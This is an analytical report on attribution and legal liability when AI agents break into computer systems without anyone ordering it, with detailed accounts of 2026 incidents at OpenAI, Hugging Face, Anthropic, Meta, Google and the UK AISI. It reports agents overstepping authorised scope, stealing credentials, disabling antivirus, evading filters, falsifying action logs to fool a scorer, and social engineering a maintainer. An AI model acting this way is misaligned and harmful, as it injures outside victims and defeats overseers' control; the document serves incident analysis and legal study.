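# Attribution, deterrence and liability when an AI agent attacks and nobody meant it to

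## What intent does in security, criminal law and tort

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser and a command line, to plan and carry out many steps by itself. Each agent has a developer, the company that trains the model, and a deployer, the person or organisation that sets the agent running. One company may be both. In 2026 some agents broke into outside computer systems during ordinary jobs or tests, although no person had told them to. Such an event is an unmotivated intrusion, meaning access to a computer system that looks like an attack but that no person ordered or wanted. These intrusions are awkward for security investigators, criminal courts and the courts that award compensation, because all of them rely to some extent on what somebody meant to do.

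Suppose a company finds two break-ins, a month apart, in its logs. Each time, the intruder logged in to a storage server with a password an employee had left in a public file, used a known flaw to gain administrator rights and copied one large database. The log entries are almost identical. The first intruder was a thief who planned to sell the customer records. The second was an AI agent whose deployer had given it a data-analysis exercise and left it running overnight. The database held figures that would complete the exercise.

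An investigator can start looking for the thief among the buyers of customer records and the groups that make a living from them, but what the agent took has no buyer. A prosecutor can charge the thief under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States federal law against unauthorised computer access. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) is certain that a human who knowingly exploited a flaw to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime, but finds it harder to say what follows when an agent does the same. In the agent's case, the prosecutor has a completed break-in, but the deployer was asleep when it happened. The company's own lawyer is better placed, because the clean-up cost as much in both cases and a negligence claim does not require intent.

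### Who gains

In security, attribution means working out which machine, operator and sponsor are behind an intrusion. Lin observes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that it usually becomes a concern only after investigators have concluded that an incident was foul play, meaning intentional harm. In Lin's example, a spreadsheet vanishes from Bill's computer, and network records point to the computer of his supervisor, Susan. She may have deleted the file on purpose or by accident, or an intruder may have worked through her computer. The technical staff have to determine first whether the deletion was deliberate, and then whether Susan intended it. An agent's break-in is hard to classify at the first step, because its actions are too well directed for an accident, yet nobody had the ill intent that foul play implies.

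Motive is also evidence of identity. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into a tactical level (how the intruder got in), an operational level (the design of the attack and the profile of the attacker) and a strategic level (who is responsible, and why they did it). Certainty tends to fall at the higher levels, because log files can show how the intruder got in but "exploit code rarely reveals motivation". Analysts therefore reason from what the intruder took. Credit card numbers suggest organised criminals, product designs suggest a competitor in a country that practises economic espionage, and papers on military strategy suggest an intelligence agency. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a practitioner's guide, includes "targeting intent" alongside signals such as tooling and infrastructure.

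This reasoning was unreliable even before AI agents. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes researchers' efforts to tie hacking groups to particular countries by asking who benefits (*cui bono*) as largely subjective. But with a human intruder the question at least has an answer, because somebody expected to benefit.

An attacker's intent also matters in court. The federal crime of economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents (Eichensehr 2020). In assessing the risk to victims of data breaches, judges have assumed that hackers intend to commit fraud. That assumption is weak if an AI agent copied the records to finish an exercise, because the data may never reach a fraudster.

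### The ladder of mental states

Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, or mens rea, as well as a forbidden act. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) notes that federal statutes don't use uniform terms for mental states, and that courts sometimes look to the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* for guidance. The Code, an influential model statute, ranks four mental states.

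A person acts purposely when a result is their conscious object. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a baseball fan in a rooftop restaurant who throws a glass at a rival supporter below, hoping to hit him. A person acts knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain, as when the fan drops the glass onto a crowd without particularly wanting to hit anyone. A person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when the fan stands the glass on the ledge, realises that somebody may knock it off, and leaves it there anyway. A negligent fan leaves the glass in the same place without thinking of the danger, although a reasonable person would have seen it.

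For an unmotivated intrusion, the important distinction is between recklessness and negligence. By definition nobody set out to cause the break-in, and a deployer who was practically certain it would happen would be hard to distinguish from one who ordered it. The remaining question is whether someone saw the risk and went ahead. The Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 decision about criminal threats, treats recklessness as morally culpable because it involves a "deliberate decision to endanger another". Negligence is an objective standard that depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, whatever the defendant had in mind. Where a criminal law names no mental state, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness. Even where negligence is enough, the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, so an ordinary slip is not a crime.

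A few offences require no mental state at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, they generally concern dangerous things, such as explosives and toxic substances, that people should expect to be regulated.

The Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. Its levels of culpability therefore don't apply to an agent, however deliberate the agent's plan looks, and a prosecutor must find a human or corporate defendant. The mental state must also cover each material element of the offence, so a deployer who purposely starts an agent has not, for that reason alone, purposely entered anybody's server.

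### Three kinds of tort

A tort is a wrong for which the injured party can sue, while a crime is prosecuted by the state. The plaintiff usually wants money and has to show only that the claim is more probable than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* credits the jurists Oliver Wendell Holmes and Frederick Pollock with dividing torts into those that require intention, those that require negligence, and those for which liability is strict. This division still organises the subject.

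Intentional torts include battery, the deliberate harmful or offensive touching of another person. They are the part of tort law closest to criminal law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), they are also more likely to lead to punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss and are meant to punish.

Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. Good intentions are no defence. In the leading case, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable even though it accepted that he had done his best.

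Under strict liability, the defendant pays even after taking all reasonable care. The best-known example is product liability, which lets a person injured by a defective product recover from the seller without proving carelessness. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Tort law is therefore the field that least requires a motivated actor. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* accordingly expected civil suits over rogue agents to rely mainly on negligence, which would require the plaintiff to show that an AI company failed to guard against foreseeable harm.

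### Four ways an agent comes to break in

The phrase "an AI agent hacked us" covers four different situations, and the law and the detective work differ among them.

If a person orders the attack, the agent is a tool and the motive is that person's. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, a presidential executive order of June 2026 already directs the Department of Justice to prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully.

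An outsider may also hijack someone else's agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent will read. Lin describes an older equivalent, in which George, at a keyboard in Greece, attacks a Defense Department computer through a machine he controls that belongs to Karen, an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. The deployer of a hijacked agent is in Karen's position. Investigators trace the attack to the deployer first and may get no further, but someone in George's position still intended it.

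Ordered attacks and hijackings can be very hard to solve, but the difficulty is familiar. A human being had a reason, so the usual questions about gain, knowledge and purpose have true answers. The term "unmotivated intrusion" covers the two situations in which no such person exists.

In one of them, a person gives a loose instruction and the agent takes it further than the person meant. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a man who told his AI assistant in August 2026 to book him a gym class. The agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which moved the man up a place. Nothing in Tuquero's account suggests that he asked it to remove anyone.

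In the other, the task is clear and lawful, but the agent itself chooses an unlawful way to complete it. For example, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the solution to a test.

These two overlap, since the gym agent also chose its own methods, but they differ in how much evidence the deployer's words provide. "Get me in, whatever it takes" is at least some evidence that the deployer did not care about the means. A court that wants to find fault when the instruction was only "Solve this problem" has to look at how the developer trained the model, and at what the deployer knew about it and let it access.

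### Why an agent breaks in without malice

Training explains much of this behaviour. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each result, and training makes the kinds of steps that preceded a high score more likely. The score commonly depends much more on the result than on how the model reached it. If a model passes by finding a leftover answer key, it gets the same score as it would for honest work, and training reinforces the shortcut. Developers also want agents that keep going after a setback, so they reward persistence. Tuquero reports that some highly persistent agents looked for ways to cheat when given impossible tasks, and that cheating can extend to unauthorised access to the internet and other resources.

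A system with that history treats a login page or a blocked connection as one more obstacle to finishing the task, much like a missing file. It need not be hostile to do so. In Tuquero's article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared such an agent to a chess program that beats its human opponent: "it's just a program pursuing its objectives". Developers also train models against hacking, and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University described the problem as a conflict between the training to follow a user's instructions and other expectations, such as not breaking into systems. This explains a general tendency, but establishing why a particular agent took a particular step requires the records of that incident.

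So the agent's conduct is purposeful in the sense that, if a human had written the same plan, a prosecutor would offer it as proof of purpose. But no person had that purpose. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the "responsibility gap", a term from Andreas Matthias's 2004 article on machines that learn. The idea is that people answer for a machine because they can predict and control it, and a learning machine is harder to predict and control. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) defines the gap as a mismatch between how we attribute responsibility and how we think we ought to. It also describes the legal norm that the gap threatens, which is that when an object does harm, either responsibility traces back to a person, such as the owner of an animal or the maker of a product, or the event counts as an act of God.

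The standard reply is that an AI agent's actions still trace back to the people who designed it, trained it and chose to use it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that these people "are always the real parties in interest". This is a persuasive answer to who should bear the cost, although it leaves open how a developer and a deployer should split it. It helps a prosecutor less, because even after finding the right person, the prosecutor must still prove what that person knew.

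## Intrusions by agents that nobody told to attack

The best-documented intrusion that nobody ordered was at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, which some press accounts wrongly give as the date of the intrusion. Two long accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report in which OpenAI reconstructs events from the spring onwards. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

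### The test and the early warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a specified security flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string, called the flag, from a machine inside the test environment. OpenAI had therefore asked its agents to hack something. But the instructions limited them to one flaw in one target and, METR found, included a warning that any other route to the flag would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. It also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, to measure the models' full capability.

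Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of them have never been solved by any model. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that the intended flaw is no use against 30 to 40% of the target programs.

The trouble started earlier, with agents that were doing other work. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete from files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it and tried to break into Artifactory, an internal server that supplied agents with software packages and was one of the few things the agent could reach. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which needed a protein database it could not get, left a note there on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if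 found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. They didn't have to break in, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents on an unrelated job found six Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that connects this episode to the July attack, but its agents were using strangers' Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

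On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff who responded traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the server as a message board and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on for another week, until the volume of their activity took the server down late on 4 July.

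Staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken full control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a clean replacement and told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. The responders of 27 June had known about the board for more than a week, but the leaders treated the episode only as a compromised server.

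OpenAI has since installed a system that monitors what its models write while they work. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The company also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. A research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in teams, and the first message board and the unintended internet access were available during part of that training. As training went on, cheating and probing the surrounding infrastructure both became more common. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward.

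### The intrusion of 10 to 13 July

On 8 July agents got back onto the internet through the rebuilt server. That evening an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a new message board. By METR's count, more than 50 agents were on it within a few hours and about 1,200 by 13 July, and together they sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some began handing out assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteers' chances of passing.

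Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check the log of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI had no such check in place, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to evade the check they expected, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

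Accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which the company concluded that the aim was to steal the test solutions. OpenAI gives much the same explanation. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time. Information about the scorer was a motive for 97 of them, and solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Even so, the difference suggests that inferring an agent's purpose from what it took is risky. Hugging Face had a detailed log of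 the intrusion, but only OpenAI held the transcripts that contained the evidence about the scorer.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent made a Hugging Face server disclose confidential settings, including credentials for internal systems. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers, and they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after the first command.

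According to METR, about 700 agents took part. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face, the victim, counted the individual actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, and the later reconstruction that Schneier quotes gives about 17,600 recovered actions.

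The agents had other victims besides Hugging Face. They broke into an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the public, and launched much of the attack from there. They also stored stolen credentials and other material in someone else's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those that had been coordinating the attack. METR suspects that an external process shut them down, but does not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The two companies took another week to establish where the agents had come from.

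### What the agents wrote about it

Models of this kind write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they act. This is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but it is the closest evidence there is to a record of deliberation. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often recognised the attack as out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them wrote. Another noted that the attack fell outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of its task.

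Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. METR describes one agent that declined altogether after working out that another agent was probably behind some malicious datasets on Hugging Face. In METR's paraphrase, its reasoning ended, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." Other agents held back only from particular actions. One had a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and left them alone because of the "huge ethical risks", but continued to use stolen credentials. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to gain access.

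No agent told a human what was happening. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent even considered telling one. One of these agents decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

Most of the agents' deception was aimed at the automated scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified some entries in the log of their own actions as small trials of a method for fooling it. METR found few signs that agents were trying to hide from people. The clearest was their use of harmless-sounding labels for malicious changes to Hugging Face's code.

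All this is evidence of what the agents had worked out, not of what anybody at OpenAI knew. The important evidence on that question is the sequence of warnings in May, June and early July, which METR did not investigate.

### How far the outside investigation went

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The two organisations had agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts the team read date from 7 July or later. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had investigated the incident. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so what we know of the alert on 27 June and the advice to let the run continue depends on OpenAI's own account. The company had little reason to invent embarrassing facts, but it chose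 which facts to publish.

The evidence is much better for the days of the attack. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and estimates that the agents in them account for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes), so the team had to delegate most of the analysis to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model's analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had misled the team.

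OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it let METR quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word. METR says the report notes each place where OpenAI removed something important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, apart from roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest of the six dated from April. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not managed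 to reach the third when it published the report on 30 July.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret, the "flag", on another machine in a fictional network. The security firm Irregular supplied the test environment. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. While searching for the flag, the models came across real computers and attacked them, without having to escape from anything.

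The three models behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real. In the exercise given to Claude Opus 4.7, the fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each of these runs the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning, but this never made it stop.

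Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to gain further access. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later convinced itself that everything around it was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

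The newest of the three, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (giving models the right aims). Its explanation is that the models believed they were in a simulation because Anthropic had told them so. That is reasonable for the research model and, on a generous reading, for Mythos 5, but it fits poorly with the Opus 4.7 runs, which make up four of the six.

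Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Shepparton News' *Meta’s AI model hacked another company during testing*. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that no model had escaped from a sandbox. Irregular's test environment had thus exposed outsiders to two developers' models, so a victim seeking to hold someone responsible would have to consider the environment's supplier as well as the model's developer.

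Google's model also carried out three intrusions, which became public in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, summarises Google's account. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and each time it withdrew after identifying the systems as a real company's. Google had known about the intrusions since July but had not considered them worth disclosing, because the model had done no harm and had stopped.

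### When the tester leaves the internet open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It too had switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at one cybersecurity challenge by seven different models. In 10 of those attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

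In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, whereas the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases broke in. AISI concedes, however, that in several cases only an alert person stopped the agent from succeeding.

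AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. This mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because other agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told.

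### Agents with office jobs

Every break-in described so far in this section grew out of a technical test or training run, and in most cases somebody had asked the agent to hack a pretend target. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes three experiments that cast doubt on whether those requests caused the break-ins. The firm built a simulated network for a made-up company and gave agents routine office work. The instructions did not mention security, hacking or exploitation, but they included encouragement that developers commonly add to make agents finish their work, such as the advice to analyse an error and "find a way to proceed".

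In one experiment, a lead agent asked a second agent to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki. When the wiki denied access, the lead agent rejected that as a reason for failure and kept pressing until the second agent found a secret in the wiki's source code and used it to pose as an administrator. In another experiment, an agent in charge of a backup server had to download a file that was in fact malware, and the antivirus software blocked it. The agent found an administrator's password in a local file, turned off the protection and completed the download.

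In the remaining experiment, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them. A malicious user asked for a post containing a password. The reviewing agent objected at first, but the writing agent persuaded it that management had approved the post. A filter then blocked the password, so the agents disguised it in a form the filter did not recognise.

Irregular names four contributing factors: the freedom to run any command, instructions to persist, obstacles such as an "access denied" message, and agents that pressure each other. It suggests that a typical employee would stop at "access denied" while a security researcher would look for a way around it, and that models have been trained on a great deal of security research.

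These results show that an agent can turn to hacking without being given a hacking task, but not how often this happens. Irregular reports only that it happened in "a meaningful fraction of runs", and all the victims were simulated. The firm also mentions a real case from February 2026, in which a coding agent trying to stop a web server was blocked by a login barrier. The agent found another way to get full control of the machine and used it without asking.

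### Who had asked for what

None of the real incidents had a human attacker behind it. Among the simulated ones, the exception is Irregular's social media experiment, where a person wanted the password to get out, although the agents devised the method. The OpenAI case resembles a hijacking in one way, because many agents took assignments from the message board and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions. But the assignments came from other agents that OpenAI had started, so there is no outsider to blame.

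OpenAI's agents had a clear, lawful task with an explicit limit, and they chose to go beyond it. The wiki and backup agents and the coding agent of February belong in the same group. The Anthropic and AISI cases are closer to that of the man who wanted a gym class, because the testers asked for an attack and didn't say clearly enough where it should end. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag. Meta's case probably belongs with these two, because its model was working in the same faulty environment.

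Most of these agents had run into an obstacle. On OpenAI's message board, 93% of the tasks discussed were among the 198 that no model has solved. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the Claude models turned to real companies after failing to reach the fictional one. Many of the intrusions began with ordinary lapses by people, such as weak passwords or credentials left in public view, although OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws.

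The developers' usual safeguards were missing or reduced in the test incidents whose set-up is public. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and controls used in the public version of ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This finding comes from preliminary experiments on a single test.

Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how often agents attack without being told to in ordinary use. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The two figures measure different things, because AISI gave every agent internet access, set them all the same difficult challenge and counted failed attempts. Both figures cover only tests whose records somebody later read.

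## Tracing an intrusion when there is no motive to reason from

By 16 July Hugging Face had locked its intruders out and logged more than 17,000 of their actions, but it could not tell whose agents they were. Investigators answer that question with methods developed for human attackers, who keep regular hours, reuse their tools and want something from the victim. Some of these methods work just as well on an AI agent, but others can leave investigators confident in a wrong answer.

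### How investigators name an intruder

An investigation usually begins with an indicator of compromise, such as a suspicious network address or the digital fingerprint of a known malicious program. Investigators work through the tactical, operational and strategic levels that Rid and Buchanan distinguish, often going back and forth. Operational analysts combine the technicians' findings with what they know about the victim and the political situation, and develop competing explanations. Leaders and senior analysts then test these explanations and judge who was responsible and why.

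Logs alone are rarely enough to answer that last question. In 1998 American officials discovered that somebody was copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. According to Rid and Buchanan, the investigators started from forensic data but added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. This combined evidence allowed them to attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. In other cases investigators trace an intrusion through an individual. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike connected the online name "cpyy" to a real man, then found pictures in his online photo album that led to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

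The Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013, instead uses the same evidence to describe each step of an intrusion as a relation between four things: an adversary, a capability (such as malware), the infrastructure that delivers it, and a victim. An analyst who knows one of the four uses it to look for the others. For example, malware on a victim's server may contact a certain address, the same address may appear in a second victim's logs, and those logs may record a mistake that identifies the adversary. Rid and Buchanan call the model one of the two most influential contributions to intrusion analysis, but warn that its mathematical notation may suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

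The Diamond Model also separates the adversary's operator, who carries out the intrusion, from its customer, who stands to benefit, though they may be the same person. In an unmotivated intrusion, the operator is a program and there is no customer, so an analyst can identify the capability, the infrastructure and the victim and still have nobody to name as the adversary.

### What the usual clues are worth

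Attackers often save effort by reusing the machines they work from, so a server that turns up in two break-ins can connect them. OpenAI's agents mostly used other people's machines. They ran commands from the application they had broken into at Modal, passed requests through short-lived tunnels and returned results through public paste sites. OpenAI reports that the script they installed on Hugging Face's servers collected its instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Anyone tracing these connections would have reached one uninvolved party after another. Hugging Face corrected part of its own account on 30 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that an unknown third party had set up the application at Modal and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a security test, and that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part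 in OpenAI's operation.

Code can connect attacks in the same way. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared modules that few people could have obtained. Widely used tools are much weaker evidence, and agents use those too. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's own network downloaded a public exploit for a recent Linux flaw and adapted it to the machine they were on. Agents can also write new code for every step. In a report on detecting AI attackers led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect the recognisable traces of agents to be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks, and to go out of date sooner. Hugging Face recognised from the traces of its intrusion that the attacker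 was an agent framework, which seemed to be built on software for security research, but it did not identify the model inside.

Attackers' working hours have been a useful clue to their location. When the United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, the evidence included the schedule of their malware, which contacted its operators during the Shanghai business day and went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. The agents that broke into Hugging Face moved through its systems over a weekend because OpenAI had started their test runs in the days before, whereas a human group might choose a weekend because few staff are on duty. METR found that more agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and that a large share stopped together on the 12th. This timing doesn't reveal the operator's time zone, but the sudden simultaneous starts and stops suggest one computing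 system rather than many human hackers.

Language is also weaker evidence of origin when the attacker is an AI agent. The security firm Kaspersky suspected that Spanish speakers wrote a spying program called Careto, partly because of slang in its file names. An agent's word choice presumably reflects its training data and instructions, so it might help identify a model but is a poor guide to a country.

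The skill an attack requires can shorten the list of suspects. Stuxnet exploited four or five previously unknown flaws, and its makers would have needed centrifuges like Iran's to test it on, which ruled out nearly everybody except a few governments. Similar reasoning worked at Hugging Face. Cameron reports in *The five-day gap*, an analysis for lawyers, that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said it suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. But the sophistication was really evidence of a very capable model, and other people can rent or download those. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that criminal groups could become able to carry out attacks that once took a state's resources, and individuals could become able to carry out attacks that once took a criminal group.

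Investigators have caught careful people through their mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a post giving an email address with his real name. An agent has no personal history of this kind, but it can leave traces of its deployer, and Hugging Face's evidence did include the name of an OpenAI server. Attempts at concealment are harder to interpret. Rid and Buchanan suggest that they may reveal a fear of reprisal. Hugging Face found encrypted commands and decoy activity, which would fit a criminal afraid of the police, but OpenAI's agents directed most of their deception at an automated scorer.

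One of the less familiar clues would have been fairly useful here. Rid and Buchanan note that an intruder who repeats a successful break-in may belong to a large organisation with a confused way of assigning tasks. Several of OpenAI's agents did this, reproducing the same trick for reading files on Hugging Face's servers.

The remaining clue is the choice of target. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, the only customer content the intruder read was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. Answers to a security test are of little use to a fraudster, and the intruder made no demand that might have shown who stood to gain. An investigator can instead ask whose task the data would help complete. Here, that points to organisations that run such tests and have a model capable of the attack. This shortlist is useful, but ExploitGym is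 a published test, so anyone with a capable model could have been running it.

### How two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face published its notice three days after it had shut the agents out. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which The Decoder identifies as the FBI. To analyse the log, the company had first tried commercial AI models, but they refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and finished in hours a reconstruction that would normally take days.

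Even so, Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack. In its notice, the company considered two possibilities: a hosted commercial model that somebody had "jailbroken", or tricked into ignoring its safety rules, and an open-weight model without restrictions. Both imply that somebody wanted the attack, and neither fits a developer that had switched off the filters on its own models for a test.

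OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder was its own when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It had read the notice and, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving its internal package server. The cause was a new attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nothing suggested a link with Hugging Face. While investigating, the security team examined a file that agents in an earlier run had stored with an outside company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The file led to a single account there. The account belonged to an uninvolved user, and the agents had been using it to store stolen material, including Hugging Face credentials.

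On 20 July OpenAI passed these credentials on so that Hugging Face could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the break-in, and that its own investigation had also turned up the host name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by trying to help. OpenAI made this public the next day.

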